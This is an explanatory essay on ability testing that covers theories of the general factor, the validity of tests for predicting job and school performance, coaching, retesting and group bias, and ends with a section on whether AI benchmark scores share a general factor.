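Unreliable scoring makes the measured correlation between aptitude and first aid performance much lower, but it doesn't explain the low correlations for shooting and grenades, which depend more on physical skill. Even so, Cucina and Hayes report a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning correlated .27 with handgun accuracy after correction.

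The validity for the job as a whole therefore depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose the Marine Corps judges riflemen only on navigation and live fire, and scores on the two tasks are unrelated. If navigation counts three times as much as live fire, the aptitude score will correlate with overall performance at about .52. If live fire counts three times as much as navigation, the correlation falls to about .28. The test and the Marines are the same in both cases, but the Marine Corps has defined a good rifleman differently.

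An ability test has a separate validity for each criterion. The estimates of .51, .31 and .22 are for predicting supervisors' ratings, so an employer can't use them to judge how well a test predicts skill at a particular task, success in training or the amount of work a person completes.

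## What do ability tests measure, and why is that still disputed?

Marine recruits' scores on entrance tests taken at a desk predict how well they find their way across open country. Such predictions are possible because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists agree on this pattern but have disputed its cause for more than a century.

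### The positive manifold and the general factor

Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively, though some pairs correlate more strongly than others. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, describe the pattern as robust, because it appears in many populations and doesn't depend on the exact tasks. In an invented battery of four tests, the correlations might be:

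| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern completion | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | .72 | .63 | .54 |
| Arithmetic | .72 | – | .56 | .48 |
| Pattern completion | .63 | .56 | – | .42 |
| Digit memory | .54 | .48 | .42 | – |

A general factor summarises the table with one number for each test, its loading, which is the correlation between the test and the factor. If the factor is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the correlations. The square of the vocabulary loading is

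(.72 × .63) / .56 = .81,

so the loading is .90. Dividing vocabulary's correlations by .90 gives .80 for arithmetic, .70 for pattern completion and .60 for digit memory.

With only three tests, we would usually get loadings like these whatever caused the correlations. With a fourth test, the one-factor account can fail, because the same loadings must also reproduce the correlations of digit memory with arithmetic (.80 × .60 = .48) and with pattern completion (.70 × .60 = .42), as they do here.

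The square of a test's loading is the proportion of its variance shared with the factor. This proportion averages 57.5% in this example and typically 40% to 60% in real batteries, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

Real correlations rarely fit a single factor this neatly. Two vocabulary tests, for instance, usually correlate more closely than their loadings on the general factor imply. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll analysed 461 data sets and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top and narrower abilities such as memory and visual processing below it. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had proposed a similar list of narrower abilities with no general factor above them. Psychologists later merged the two schemes into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which is now the standard classification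 of cognitive abilities.

Neither the factor nor the hierarchy shows why the tests correlate. A consumer price index also summarises many prices that tend to rise together, but it doesn't cause them to rise. Conway and colleagues describe the dispute as whether the general factor is a cause of test performance or only a consequence of it.

### A single underlying ability

The English psychologist Charles Spearman treated the general factor as a cause. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he complained that laboratory measurements, such as the time a person takes to press a button, had little proven connection with mental life outside the laboratory. To establish that connection with correlations, he tested how finely schoolchildren could distinguish sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence.

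In Spearman's theory, every test measures general ability plus a specific ability that only that test requires. Tests that depend heavily on general ability correlate strongly with one another. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, notes that among Spearman's pupils, distinguishing pitch loaded less on general ability than classics did. Spearman later suggested that general ability came from a kind of mental energy.

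Psychologists have since proposed processing speed, working memory (holding and using information for a short time), brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that all of these matter for intelligence but say that none is generally accepted as the single cause. Brain size, for example, correlates with intelligence at only about .4 among adults, according to Tredoux.

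### Overlapping samples of small processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, made his argument with dice. If someone throws a set of dice, leaves half of them lying and throws the other half again, the two totals correlate at .50 over many repetitions, because half the dice are common to both. More generally, the correlation between two totals is

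shared dice / √(dice in one total × dice in the other).

Thomson then invented ten "tests" and let each die stand for a small factor in the mind. Of his 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards several. No die counted towards more than five tests, so none resembled a general factor. The correlations between the tests differed by only .016 on average from those of a similar set in which 19 dice counted towards every test. Thomson estimated that a researcher would need to test more than 1,000 people to tell the two sets apart.

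Thomson and his students also threw all 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. A perfect result on Spearman's criterion for detecting a general factor was 1. The dice averaged 1.04, so they passed, although only four pairs of tests had correlations strong enough for the calculation. Thomson concluded only that Spearman's calculations could not show whether general ability existed.

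Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand. Thomson left them to chance in later versions of his theory. He supposed that the mind contains many small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

### Why correlations cannot choose between the two

Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes that vary equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the processes the test uses. If each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about 25 and correlate at about 25 / √(50 × 50) = .50. Under Spearman's theory, two tests with loadings of .71 on the general factor also correlate at .71 × .71 = .50. A researcher who has only the correlations can't tell which theory is correct.

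The match also holds for tests that use different numbers of mental processes. Suppose the four tests in the invented battery use 81, 64, 49 and 36 of the 100 processes. Vocabulary and arithmetic then share about 52 processes, and their expected correlation is 52 / √(81 × 64) = .72. The same calculation for the other pairs reproduces the rest of the table. Each test's loading is the square root of the share of processes it uses, so a test that uses 81% of them has a loading of .90.

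With only 100 processes, some pairs of tests would share more processes than others by chance. Tests that each use half of the processes would mostly correlate between .40 and .60 instead of at exactly .50. With 10,000 processes, nearly all the correlations would lie between .49 and .51. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. A general factor in the benchmark scores of AI models could be explained in the same two ways.

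Tredoux thinks that Thomson's theory only describes general ability in other words. He argues that any process, or "bond," can contribute to any test, so each one is already a small piece of general ability, and the share of processes a test uses is its general loading. The arithmetic partly supports him, since the sum of all 100 processes correlates at .71 with a test that uses half of them, exactly as a general factor would. But in Thomson's theory two people with the same sum may be strong in different processes, whereas in Spearman's theory they have the same amount of one thing.

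Van der Maas and colleagues list three other objections, which come from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

- Some very narrow tests have high general loadings, although a narrow test should use few processes.
- Tests that seem unrelated, such as searching a picture and searching one's memory, can correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
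- Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, although damage to widely shared processes should impair many.

These objections count against the simplest version of the theory, but how strong they are depends on guesses about which processes a test uses. Thomson never specified what the bonds were, and Conway and colleagues consider this the theory's main limitation.

### Abilities that help one another grow

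Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and support each other's growth. A better short-term memory helps a child learn good problem-solving strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. The idea comes from ecology, where a lake with clear water may also have many plants and fish because each helps sustain the others, not because lakes differ in some single quality.

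They describe the growth of each ability with an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢxᵢ* Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ* / *Kᵢ*.

Here *xᵢ* is the level of one ability, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach alone, and *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*.

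Each of an adult's abilities therefore equals its own limit plus the help it received from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, an average limit of 3 and a help value of .05 between every pair of abilities. With those values, the average ability ends at 12, four times the average limit.

The simulated limits were unrelated, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. The finished abilities still correlated at about .5, and a single factor fitted them well. In the equation with these values, each finished ability is proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. Because every ability includes that sum, any two of them correlate at .51.

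Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that this version of their model is statistically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings. When they made each ability help others of the same kind more (.08) than those of different kinds (.02), they obtained a hierarchy with four narrower factors and a general one. But if each ability helped only the next one in a circle, no factor model would give the same correlations. Correlations can therefore rule out particular versions of mutualism, but not the general idea.

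### Shared executive processes

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory, which revives Thomson's idea and specifies what the processes are. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Conway and colleagues attribute the correlation among all tests to executive processes, which many different tests use. They attribute the narrower abilities to the specific processes that tests with similar content share. On their account, no single process is necessary for every question, so there is no general ability.

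Strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. The chance of answering a question correctly is the chance of meeting its executive demands multiplied by the chance of meeting its specific ones. Someone with a 90% chance on the spatial part of a puzzle and a 40% chance on the executive part has a 36% chance of solving it. Poor control of attention therefore lowers scores on all kinds of test.

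Conway and colleagues showed in a simulation that this mechanism can produce a general factor. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people 200 unrelated processes, a quarter of them executive, and generated answers to nine tests of 100 questions each. A typical verbal question used 14 verbal processes and 6 executive ones, and a typical reasoning question used 14 executive processes and 6 reasoning ones. The standard hierarchical model, with a general factor at the top, fitted the scores almost perfectly, although the simulation contained no general ability.

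### What evidence could separate the explanations?

All four explanations fit the positive manifold, so the deciding evidence has to come from something other than a single table of correlations. An experiment that improved one skill would help, because the explanations imply different effects on the rest. If training improved people's memory for digits, these would be the expected results:

| Explanation | Effect on other tests |
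|---|---|
| Single ability | None, unless the training raised general ability, which would improve every test |
| Overlapping samples | Small gains on tests that use the same processes |
| Mutual support | Gradual gains on many tests, while abilities are still growing |
| Shared executive processes | Wide gains if the training improved an executive process, otherwise gains only on similar tests |

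Such experiments are hard to interpret because people may learn only the trained test. Researchers can also observe how children develop. If abilities support one another, a child who is ahead in one should later gain faster in others. Reviews published since 2020 describe such two-way effects between vocabulary and reading. These effects are evidence for mutualism but don't rule out a general ability, since both could operate at once.

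Mutualism also suggests that the general factor should strengthen as children grow, because their abilities have had longer to reinforce one another. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. The result counts against mutualism, but the study compared people of different ages and didn't follow the same children over time.

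Process overlap theory predicts that each executive process contributes separately to the general factor. In the simulation, three tests of executive processes each accounted for about 16% of the variance in that factor. But when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three real studies, with 243, 234 and 945 people, only one executive measure contributed separately. They attribute this to the tasks, which rarely isolate one process and often measure it unreliably. They may be right, but until better tasks exist, the theory's most distinctive claim lacks support.

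There may also be a mathematical way to distinguish a single factor from many independent processes. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, points out that if one factor determines people's expected scores on ten tests, those scores must lie along a line in ten-dimensional space, whereas many independent processes could put them almost anywhere. Chance variation in scores would blur the difference. Spearman's theory also gives each test its own specific ability, which would move people off the line, so the method may not distinguish his version from Thomson's.

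Some researchers have stopped looking for a general ability behind the scores. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, note that nobody agrees on the psychological or neural basis of such an ability, and they redefine IQ as an index that emerges from several abilities. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, blames the lack of progress on psychologists who defined intelligence by the tests, judged new tests by their correlations with old ones and excused the missing theory because the tests were useful. Akbay's account helps explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but it doesn't favour any of the four explanations.

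### Do narrower abilities predict better?

For years, the evidence suggested that a more detailed theory of ability wouldn't help employers make better predictions. In 1994 Malcolm Ree and colleagues argued that predicting job performance requires "not much more than g", or general ability. Once they knew people's g, scores for narrower abilities improved their predictions very little.

Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that this research tested the wrong narrower abilities. Ree and colleagues used the ASVAB, the US military's entrance battery, which mostly covers verbal and mathematical skills. These correlate so strongly with general ability that they have little left to add. Nye and colleagues pooled 201 samples from studies since 1990 and found usable data on six narrower abilities, including general knowledge, visual processing and processing speed.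 Adding all six to a test of general ability greatly improved the predictions:

| Outcome | Correlation, general ability alone | Correlation, with six narrower abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of job tasks | .20 | .45 |
| Success in training | .35 | .67 |
| Voluntary help to colleagues and the organisation | .10 | .32 |

The size of these gains is doubtful. In the combined formula, general ability had a large negative weight for all three outcomes (−1.08 for training), as if greater ability made people worse at learning. Nye and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlations between the predictors, such as .85 between general ability and quantitative knowledge. When predictors overlap that much, small errors in the correlations can produce large errors in the weights. The correlations also came from different studies of different people, so they may be inconsistent with each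 other.

A simplified example with two predictors shows how sensitive the method is to small changes in the correlations. Suppose general ability correlates with performance at .20, quantitative knowledge correlates with it at .30, and the two predictors correlate with each other at .85. Adding quantitative knowledge to general ability explains 6 percentage points more of the variance in performance, and general ability gets a negative weight. If general ability correlated with performance at .27, the gain would be only 2 points and the weight would be positive.

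An alternative analysis by Nye and colleagues also suggests a smaller gain. They extracted a general factor from the six narrower abilities instead of using separate tests of general ability. This factor alone correlated with success in training at .57, which is about 32% of the variance. Adding the narrower abilities raised the variance explained to 37%, a gain of about 5 percentage points instead of 33. Much of the apparent advantage of narrower abilities may therefore come from measuring general ability more broadly.

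Studies that measure both kinds of ability in the same people avoid mismatched samples, and some have found gains in prediction. Nye and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which a test of audiolinguistic ability, a narrower skill with spoken language, improved predictions of training results when added to the ASVAB. The ASVAB's own narrower scores added nothing in that study. In a 2020 study, tasks that required visual, auditory and rapid processing explained a further 8 to 10 percentage points of the variance in training performance. Those tasks also required physical coordination, which may account for some of the gain.

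If a narrower ability helps because a job requires it, that ability should predict performance better in jobs that use it heavily. Nye and colleagues found no such difference, but they counted an ability as relevant only if it matched one of the job's three most important requirements. Their studies also measured performance across a whole job, which can hide differences between tasks, even ones as large as the difference between a Marine's navigation and his shooting.

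## How can a test predict without a settled theory, and where does that fail?

People predicted tides from the phase of the moon for centuries before Isaac Newton explained how the moon moves the sea. A harbour master needed only a record of past tides in that harbour and a reason to expect the same pattern next month. Similarly, psychologists have not settled what causes the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one ability test to do well on others, but test scores predict exam results and job performance whichever explanation is right.

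### The argument that prediction needs no theory

A forecast depends on a stable relation between a score and an outcome. If a company has tested several hundred applicants and found that higher scorers later performed better, it can expect the same of new applicants who come from the same sources, take the test under the same conditions and do the same work. The company doesn't need to know what the test measures. John Hunter took this view in 1986, when he wrote that ability's prediction of performance "need not be theoretically proved". By then, hundreds of studies had found the correlation.

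Even psychologists who want more than a correlation accept that one can be enough for prediction. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher needs only that correlation and a description of the study that produced it to predict palm sweating. Similarly, an employer who doesn't care whether staff can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because the score predicts something the employer does care about.

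Forecasts are also easier to check than theories. A company can find out within a year or two whether employees who scored higher on a test do better work, while the dispute over general ability has lasted more than a century.

Researchers can sometimes extend a forecast to new workplaces without a theory. Since validities for most jobs in the aptitude battery studies were between .2 and .4, the validity for a similar job that nobody has studied is probably in that range too. But someone has to judge whether the new job is similar, and the correlations don't show which similarities matter. The forecast can fail if the new job differs in a way that matters, or if conditions change in the original one.

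### What makes a test valid?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "valid". In hiring research, a test is valid if its scores predict a criterion. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) call a test valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A shoe shop's foot gauge would predict customers' heights fairly well, but it wouldn't be a valid test of height by this definition. It measures feet, and height doesn't cause long feet, since growth produces both.

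By this standard, a test measures general ability only if that ability exists and people score higher because they have more of it. If the general factor only summarises many separate processes, the test does not measure general ability, but it still predicts the same outcomes.

Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who claims the sweaty-palms test measures proneness to anxiety has to place anxiety in a "nomological network", a set of laws that link it to other attributes and to observable things. In their example, the scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. If the test measured academic ambition instead, the scores should also correlate with social class and career aims. If they don't, that explanation becomes unlikely. Cronbach and Meehl say that researchers can adopt a construct such as anxiety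 but never prove it correct. Borsboom and colleagues object that this tradition is about meaning and correlation, whereas measurement is about causes.

The professional standards for testing define validity more practically, as how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses" (quoted in Petersen, 2024). The same scores can therefore be more valid for one purpose than for another.

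Cronbach and Meehl also think a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion its designers started with. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but thermometers proved more consistent than touch, and the kinetic theory of heat later explained their readings. Binet's scale seemed to follow the same path. Psychologists first valued it because it agreed with teachers, but by 1955 they would not reject an IQ of 135 just because three teachers called the child stupid. They would ask what was holding the child back or distorting the teachers' judgment.

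Akbay also compares intelligence tests with thermometers, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The earliest thermometers responded to air pressure as well as temperature, and physicists improved them as they learned more about heat. Intelligence tests have become more reliable, but the content of the most popular ones has hardly changed in a century, and no theory has explained intelligence the way the kinetic theory explained heat. Akbay quotes the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who in 1973 called "pragmatic predictiveness" the virtue of psychology.

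Akbay seems right about the missing theory, but forecasts can still be good without one. An early thermometer could show which of two days was hotter as long as the air pressure stayed about the same. On a mountain it would read too warm, and someone who didn't know about air pressure would have no reason to distrust it.

### New people and new kinds of work

A correlation describes the people and the work in a particular study. Admission tests predicted better than school grades at the Ivy-Plus colleges, but grades predicted better for Chicago's public school pupils, so a college that relied on results from students unlike its own could choose the weaker predictor.

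Jobs can also change. The observed validity of ability tests has fallen from .24 to .16, perhaps because ratings now depend more on teamwork. Nobody could have predicted this fall from the old correlations alone, but someone with a theory of which parts of a job depend on ability could have expected it as jobs changed.

Cronbach and Meehl note that counsellors often have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has checked the test. One of their examples is a questionnaire scale that psychologists developed from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician who knew the scale would have predicted both results from a rough idea of what it measures. Even a sketchy theory can therefore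 help predict behaviour in new situations, but they list mainly successes, and a fair test would also count the failures.

### Does one prediction equation fit every group?

An employer who uses one equation for all applicants assumes that people with the same score will perform equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. To check this, psychologists fit a separate line for each group and compare the lines, a method T. A. Cleary proposed in 1968. Comparing correlations isn't enough, because scores could correlate with performance at .30 in both groups while one group performs better at every score. A single equation would then underpredict that group's performance. In England, for instance, girls did better in their GCSEs than boys of the same general ability, so an equation based on ability alone would underpredict girls' results.

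US hiring studies usually find that a single equation used for all racial groups slightly overpredicts Black employees' job performance. Berry and Zhao (2015) conclude in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* that ability tests still overpredict African Americans' job performance.

This finding depends on the criterion as much as on the test. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by .79 standard deviations and the test predicts supervisors' ratings at .31 within each group. A common regression line then forecasts a difference in ratings of .79 × .31, or .24 standard deviations. If the actual difference is larger, the line overpredicts the lower-scoring group's ratings, and if it is smaller, the line underpredicts them. If supervisors underrate Black employees, the difference in ratings grows, and the test may seem to overpredict their job performance even if it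 does not.

*Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* avoided this problem by measuring performance objectively. It compared the performance of 972 employees at a clothing manufacturer with their scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery. The correlation was stronger for Black employees than for White employees, and a common cut-off score underpredicted the performance of Black applicants. Results from one company can't overturn a larger body of research, but they suggest that the choice of criterion may matter.

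Even a test that measures everyone equally well can give biased predictions. *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests* (Allalouf and Ben Shakhar) distinguishes bias in prediction from bias in measurement, which concerns the relation between the scores and the attribute behind them. Suppose a test measures ability with a reliability of .80 in each of two groups whose average abilities differ by one standard deviation. Because every score contains some luck, the best estimate of a person's ability is 80% of their own score plus 20% of their group's average. Two people with the same score but from different groups will therefore differ in expected ability by .20 standard deviations, and a single prediction equation used for both groups will predict slightly too high for the group with the lower average.

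### Coaching and practice

The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) describes three ways coaching could raise a score on an admission test. It could improve the skills that students need in college. It could help a student who scored too low because of anxiety or poor use of time, which makes the score more accurate. Or it could raise the score without improving the student's work, which the psychologist David McClelland called "faking high aptitude". Only this last kind of gain makes predictions worse. When a developer trains an AI model on material from a benchmark, the same question arises about whether a higher score reflects better skills.

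Suppose test scores and job performance correlate at .40 because both depend on the same ability. An employer measures both in standard deviations from the average and predicts performance as .40 × score. Half the candidates, chosen at random, then take a course that raises their scores by one standard deviation without improving their performance.

The course widens the spread of scores. Their variance rises from 1 to 1.25, because a gain that half the candidates receive has a variance of .25. The covariance between scores and performance, which is how far the two vary together, is still .40, so the correlation falls to

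.40 / √1.25 = .36.

The employer can keep the old equation or fit a new one to the mixed group, which would be .32 × score − .16. These are the averages for each half of the candidates:

| Candidates | Average test score | Actual average performance | Forecast from the old equation | Forecast from the new equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached | 1.00 | 0 | .40 | .16 |
| Uncoached | 0 | 0 | 0 | −.16 |

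The old equation overpredicts the coached candidates' performance by .40 standard deviations. The new equation overpredicts it by .16 and underpredicts the uncoached candidates' performance by .16, so it predicts a gap of .32 between people who are equally good at the job.

If the employer hires the top-scoring half, 69% of the coached candidates get jobs and only 31% of the uncoached. The employer loses little, since the average performance of the people hired falls only from .32 to .28 standard deviations above random hiring. The coaching mostly harms the uncoached candidates, and the validity coefficient barely reflects that harm. If every candidate took the course, the correlation would return to .40, but the old equation would overpredict everyone's performance by .40 standard deviations.

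Real coaching usually has a smaller effect. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar randomly assigned 366 students at Israeli preparatory institutes to a course of about 40 hours for the national university entrance test or to a control group. The coached students' scores rose about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the control group's. The scores' correlation with school-leaving exam results rose slightly in both groups, by .060 for coached students and .052 for the control group. They conclude that coaching doesn't reduce predictive validity or create a bias against uncoached students, and that this refutes the critics.

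That conclusion is too strong. If coaching raised scores by a quarter of a standard deviation without improving exam results, the correlation in a half-coached group would fall only from .400 to .397, but the old equation would overpredict the coached students' results by about .10 standard deviations. The study ended with complete data on 67 uncoached and 207 coached students, so a difference between the groups would have had to reach about .25 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The uncoached students did slightly better than the common regression line predicted, as the critics would expect, but that could easily be chance. Some of the exams also took place before the course. The study is good evidence that ordinary coaching does little damage to prediction, but not that the higher scores reflected greater ability.

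Most of the earlier studies they review found that coaching slightly improved prediction. In 1976, a researcher gave 4,559 Arab pupils in Israel about an hour of practice on Raven's Progressive Matrices. Their scores rose by half to three quarters of a standard deviation and then predicted school achievement slightly better. The pupils had never seen the test, so practice may have removed differences in how quickly they understood the instructions. A 1965 study of long courses for American military academies and selective colleges found gains of about three quarters of a standard deviation. In some of the programmes with the largest gains, students did worse academically than their scores predicted.

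Baydar (1990), in *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT*, simulated how the SAT's validity would change if coaching taught students tricks that help only on the test. Even if the share of coached students had risen by one percentage point every year, coaching would probably have lowered validity by no more than 1% in ten years.

Retaking a test may do more harm than coaching. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, report earlier estimates that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants to employers and colleges take ability tests more than once, and that scores improve with practice. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes test. Retest scores depended less on general ability and more on memory than first scores did, which eliminated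 the test's validity. In the worked example, coaching only adds points, so the scores still reflect ability. Here, practice seems to have changed what the scores measure, and an employer can't fix that by subtracting the average gain.

### Raising scores to improve the outcome

A correlation of .40 doesn't mean that raising someone's test score by one standard deviation will raise their performance by .40 standard deviations. In the coaching example, the course raised scores by one standard deviation but did not raise performance.

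Cronbach and Meehl treat this as a way to find out what a test measures. The test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves the pupil's schoolwork as well as the scores, and a poor one if it improves only the scores. The Israeli experiment can't show which happened, because the coached students were already a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation ahead of the control group on the entrance test before the course. Their exam average was about .16 standard deviations higher than the control group's.

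The largest rise in test scores happened without deliberate coaching. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn showed that average IQ scores had been rising in many countries for decades, often by about three points every ten years. Dutch military conscripts gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's test between 1952 and 1982. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the average conscript of 1982 would have outscored about 91% of those tested in 1952. Flynn doubted that Dutch men had become that much more intelligent, because such a change should have produced an obvious cultural flowering. He concluded that the tests measured a kind of abstract problem-solving only weakly linked to intelligence.

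Researchers have suggested longer schooling, better nutrition, smaller families and greater familiarity with abstract puzzles as causes of the gains. Better nutrition might improve people's work as well as their scores, while familiarity with puzzles might improve only the scores. The gains were much larger on pattern puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so an even rise in general ability can't be the whole explanation. In some countries, including Norway, scores have since fallen.

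A test can still predict well within a generation while this happens. If everyone gains the same number of points, the order of scores and their correlation with performance don't change. But forecasts from an old equation become wrong. If scores correlated .31 with performance in 1952 and performance hadn't changed by 1982, the 1952 equation would overpredict the average conscript's performance by about .41 standard deviations. Test publishers partly correct for this by periodically testing a new sample and resetting the average to 100.

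### Conclusions about one person

In the Netherlands, an IQ score can decide whether someone qualifies for special education or has access to certain healthcare. In *Intelligence tests and the individual* (2024), van Hoogdalem and Bosman call this "doorway diagnostics" and argue that it is not justified. They say researchers have shown that IQ tests are valid and reliable for groups, but that neither property holds for the individual.

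A pattern across many people may not hold within one person over time. In a running club, members who run more kilometres a week usually finish races faster, but a member who doubles her distance in the week before a race will probably finish more slowly. Statisticians call a process ergodic if the two patterns match, but the patterns often differ. The correlation between IQ scores and school results across children therefore doesn't show how one child's results would change if her score changed.

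A cut-off also makes small errors important. Suppose a service accepts only children with an IQ below 70 and uses a test with a reliability of .90. The typical error in a score is then 15 × √(1 − .90), or about 4.7 points. A child who would average 72 over many sittings would score below 70 about one time in three, so whether she gets help depends partly on luck. If average scores are still rising by three points a decade, ten-year-old norms would also raise her score by three points.

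In *On the usefulness of testing intelligence*, Hemker, Timmerman and colleagues (2025) reply that these conclusions are too absolute. They accept that measurement error and a person's circumstances are real concerns, but argue that replacing tests with non-standardised methods would make decisions more subjective and increase the risk of error. They recommend combining test scores with other valid information under decision rules set in advance. For example, a service could set a rule that any child who scores within ten points of the cut-off gets a second assessment that includes how well she copes with everyday tasks.

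The Dutch critics have a good case against basing a decision on one score alone, but a weaker one against using scores at all, because every alternative also relies on experience with other people. A teacher who thinks a child needs extra help is comparing her with earlier pupils, usually without a record of how often such judgments were right. A test-based forecast for one person describes how often people with similar scores had a certain outcome. It can't show which of those people the person will resemble, but it can still be useful if it is more accurate than the other forecasts available.

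### Forecasting, explaining and intervening

How much theory a test needs depends on what people want to do with it:

| Aim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast under the same conditions | Which applicants will do well in a job the employer has already studied? | Recent data on scores and performance, but no theory |
| Forecast under new conditions | Will the test work for a new kind of job? | New data, or a theory of what the old and new jobs have in common |
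| Explain | Why do high scorers do better? | A theory of the causes, and evidence against rival explanations |
| Intervene | Will training that raises scores also improve people's work? | An experiment, or a well-tested theory of the causes |

A test can still predict well when the explanation of what it measures is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities between words all reflect one factor, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Later, a test that asks people to arrange blocks, with instructions given in mime, turns out to reflect the same factor. The researcher's explanation was wrong, but the verbal tests predict school results as well as before.

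Intervening requires evidence about causes, but not always a full theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. An employer could likewise test a training course by assigning new staff to it at random and comparing their later work with that of new staff who didn't take it. A theory is more useful for choosing what to try. If ability improves performance mainly by helping people acquire job knowledge, as the military research suggests, teaching the job is likely to improve performance more than practising the test.

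## Do AI benchmarks share a general factor and predict other test results?

An employer can compare applicants' test scores with the later work of the people it hires, but a company choosing an AI model often has only the model's benchmark scores. Those scores are more useful if they predict how the model would do on tests it hasn't taken. They are likely to do so if models' benchmark scores share a general factor, as people's scores on ability tests do.

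### Models as test takers

Researchers look for a general factor in AI models the same way they do in people, using benchmark scores in place of ability test scores. They correlate every pair of benchmarks across models. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and law, the correlations are positive, and factor analysis can summarise them with one loading per benchmark on a single factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with people "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The method finds patterns in any table of numbers, so a general factor in models is not evidence that they think as people do.

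*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks. It found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and predicting text) and concluded that the models' capabilities were not a single ability.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reached a different result with a much larger sample. The final version, published in *Intelligence* in 2024, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of .73. Sorting the tests into the narrower abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model didn't fit the data, but a structure with a general factor and one narrower factor did. The average loading on the general factor was .81, so the factor accounted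 for about 66% of the variance in scores (.81²).

Analyses of newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). In batteries of human tests, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

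The average correlation can hide weak correlations between particular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all pairs of six benchmarks, but the correlation between HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, was only .04. Someone choosing a model to write code would have learned almost nothing from MMLU-Pro scores.

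### Does the factor only track size?

Language models differ from people in that developers can make them larger, and larger models do better on most tests. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in models is mostly a stand-in for size.

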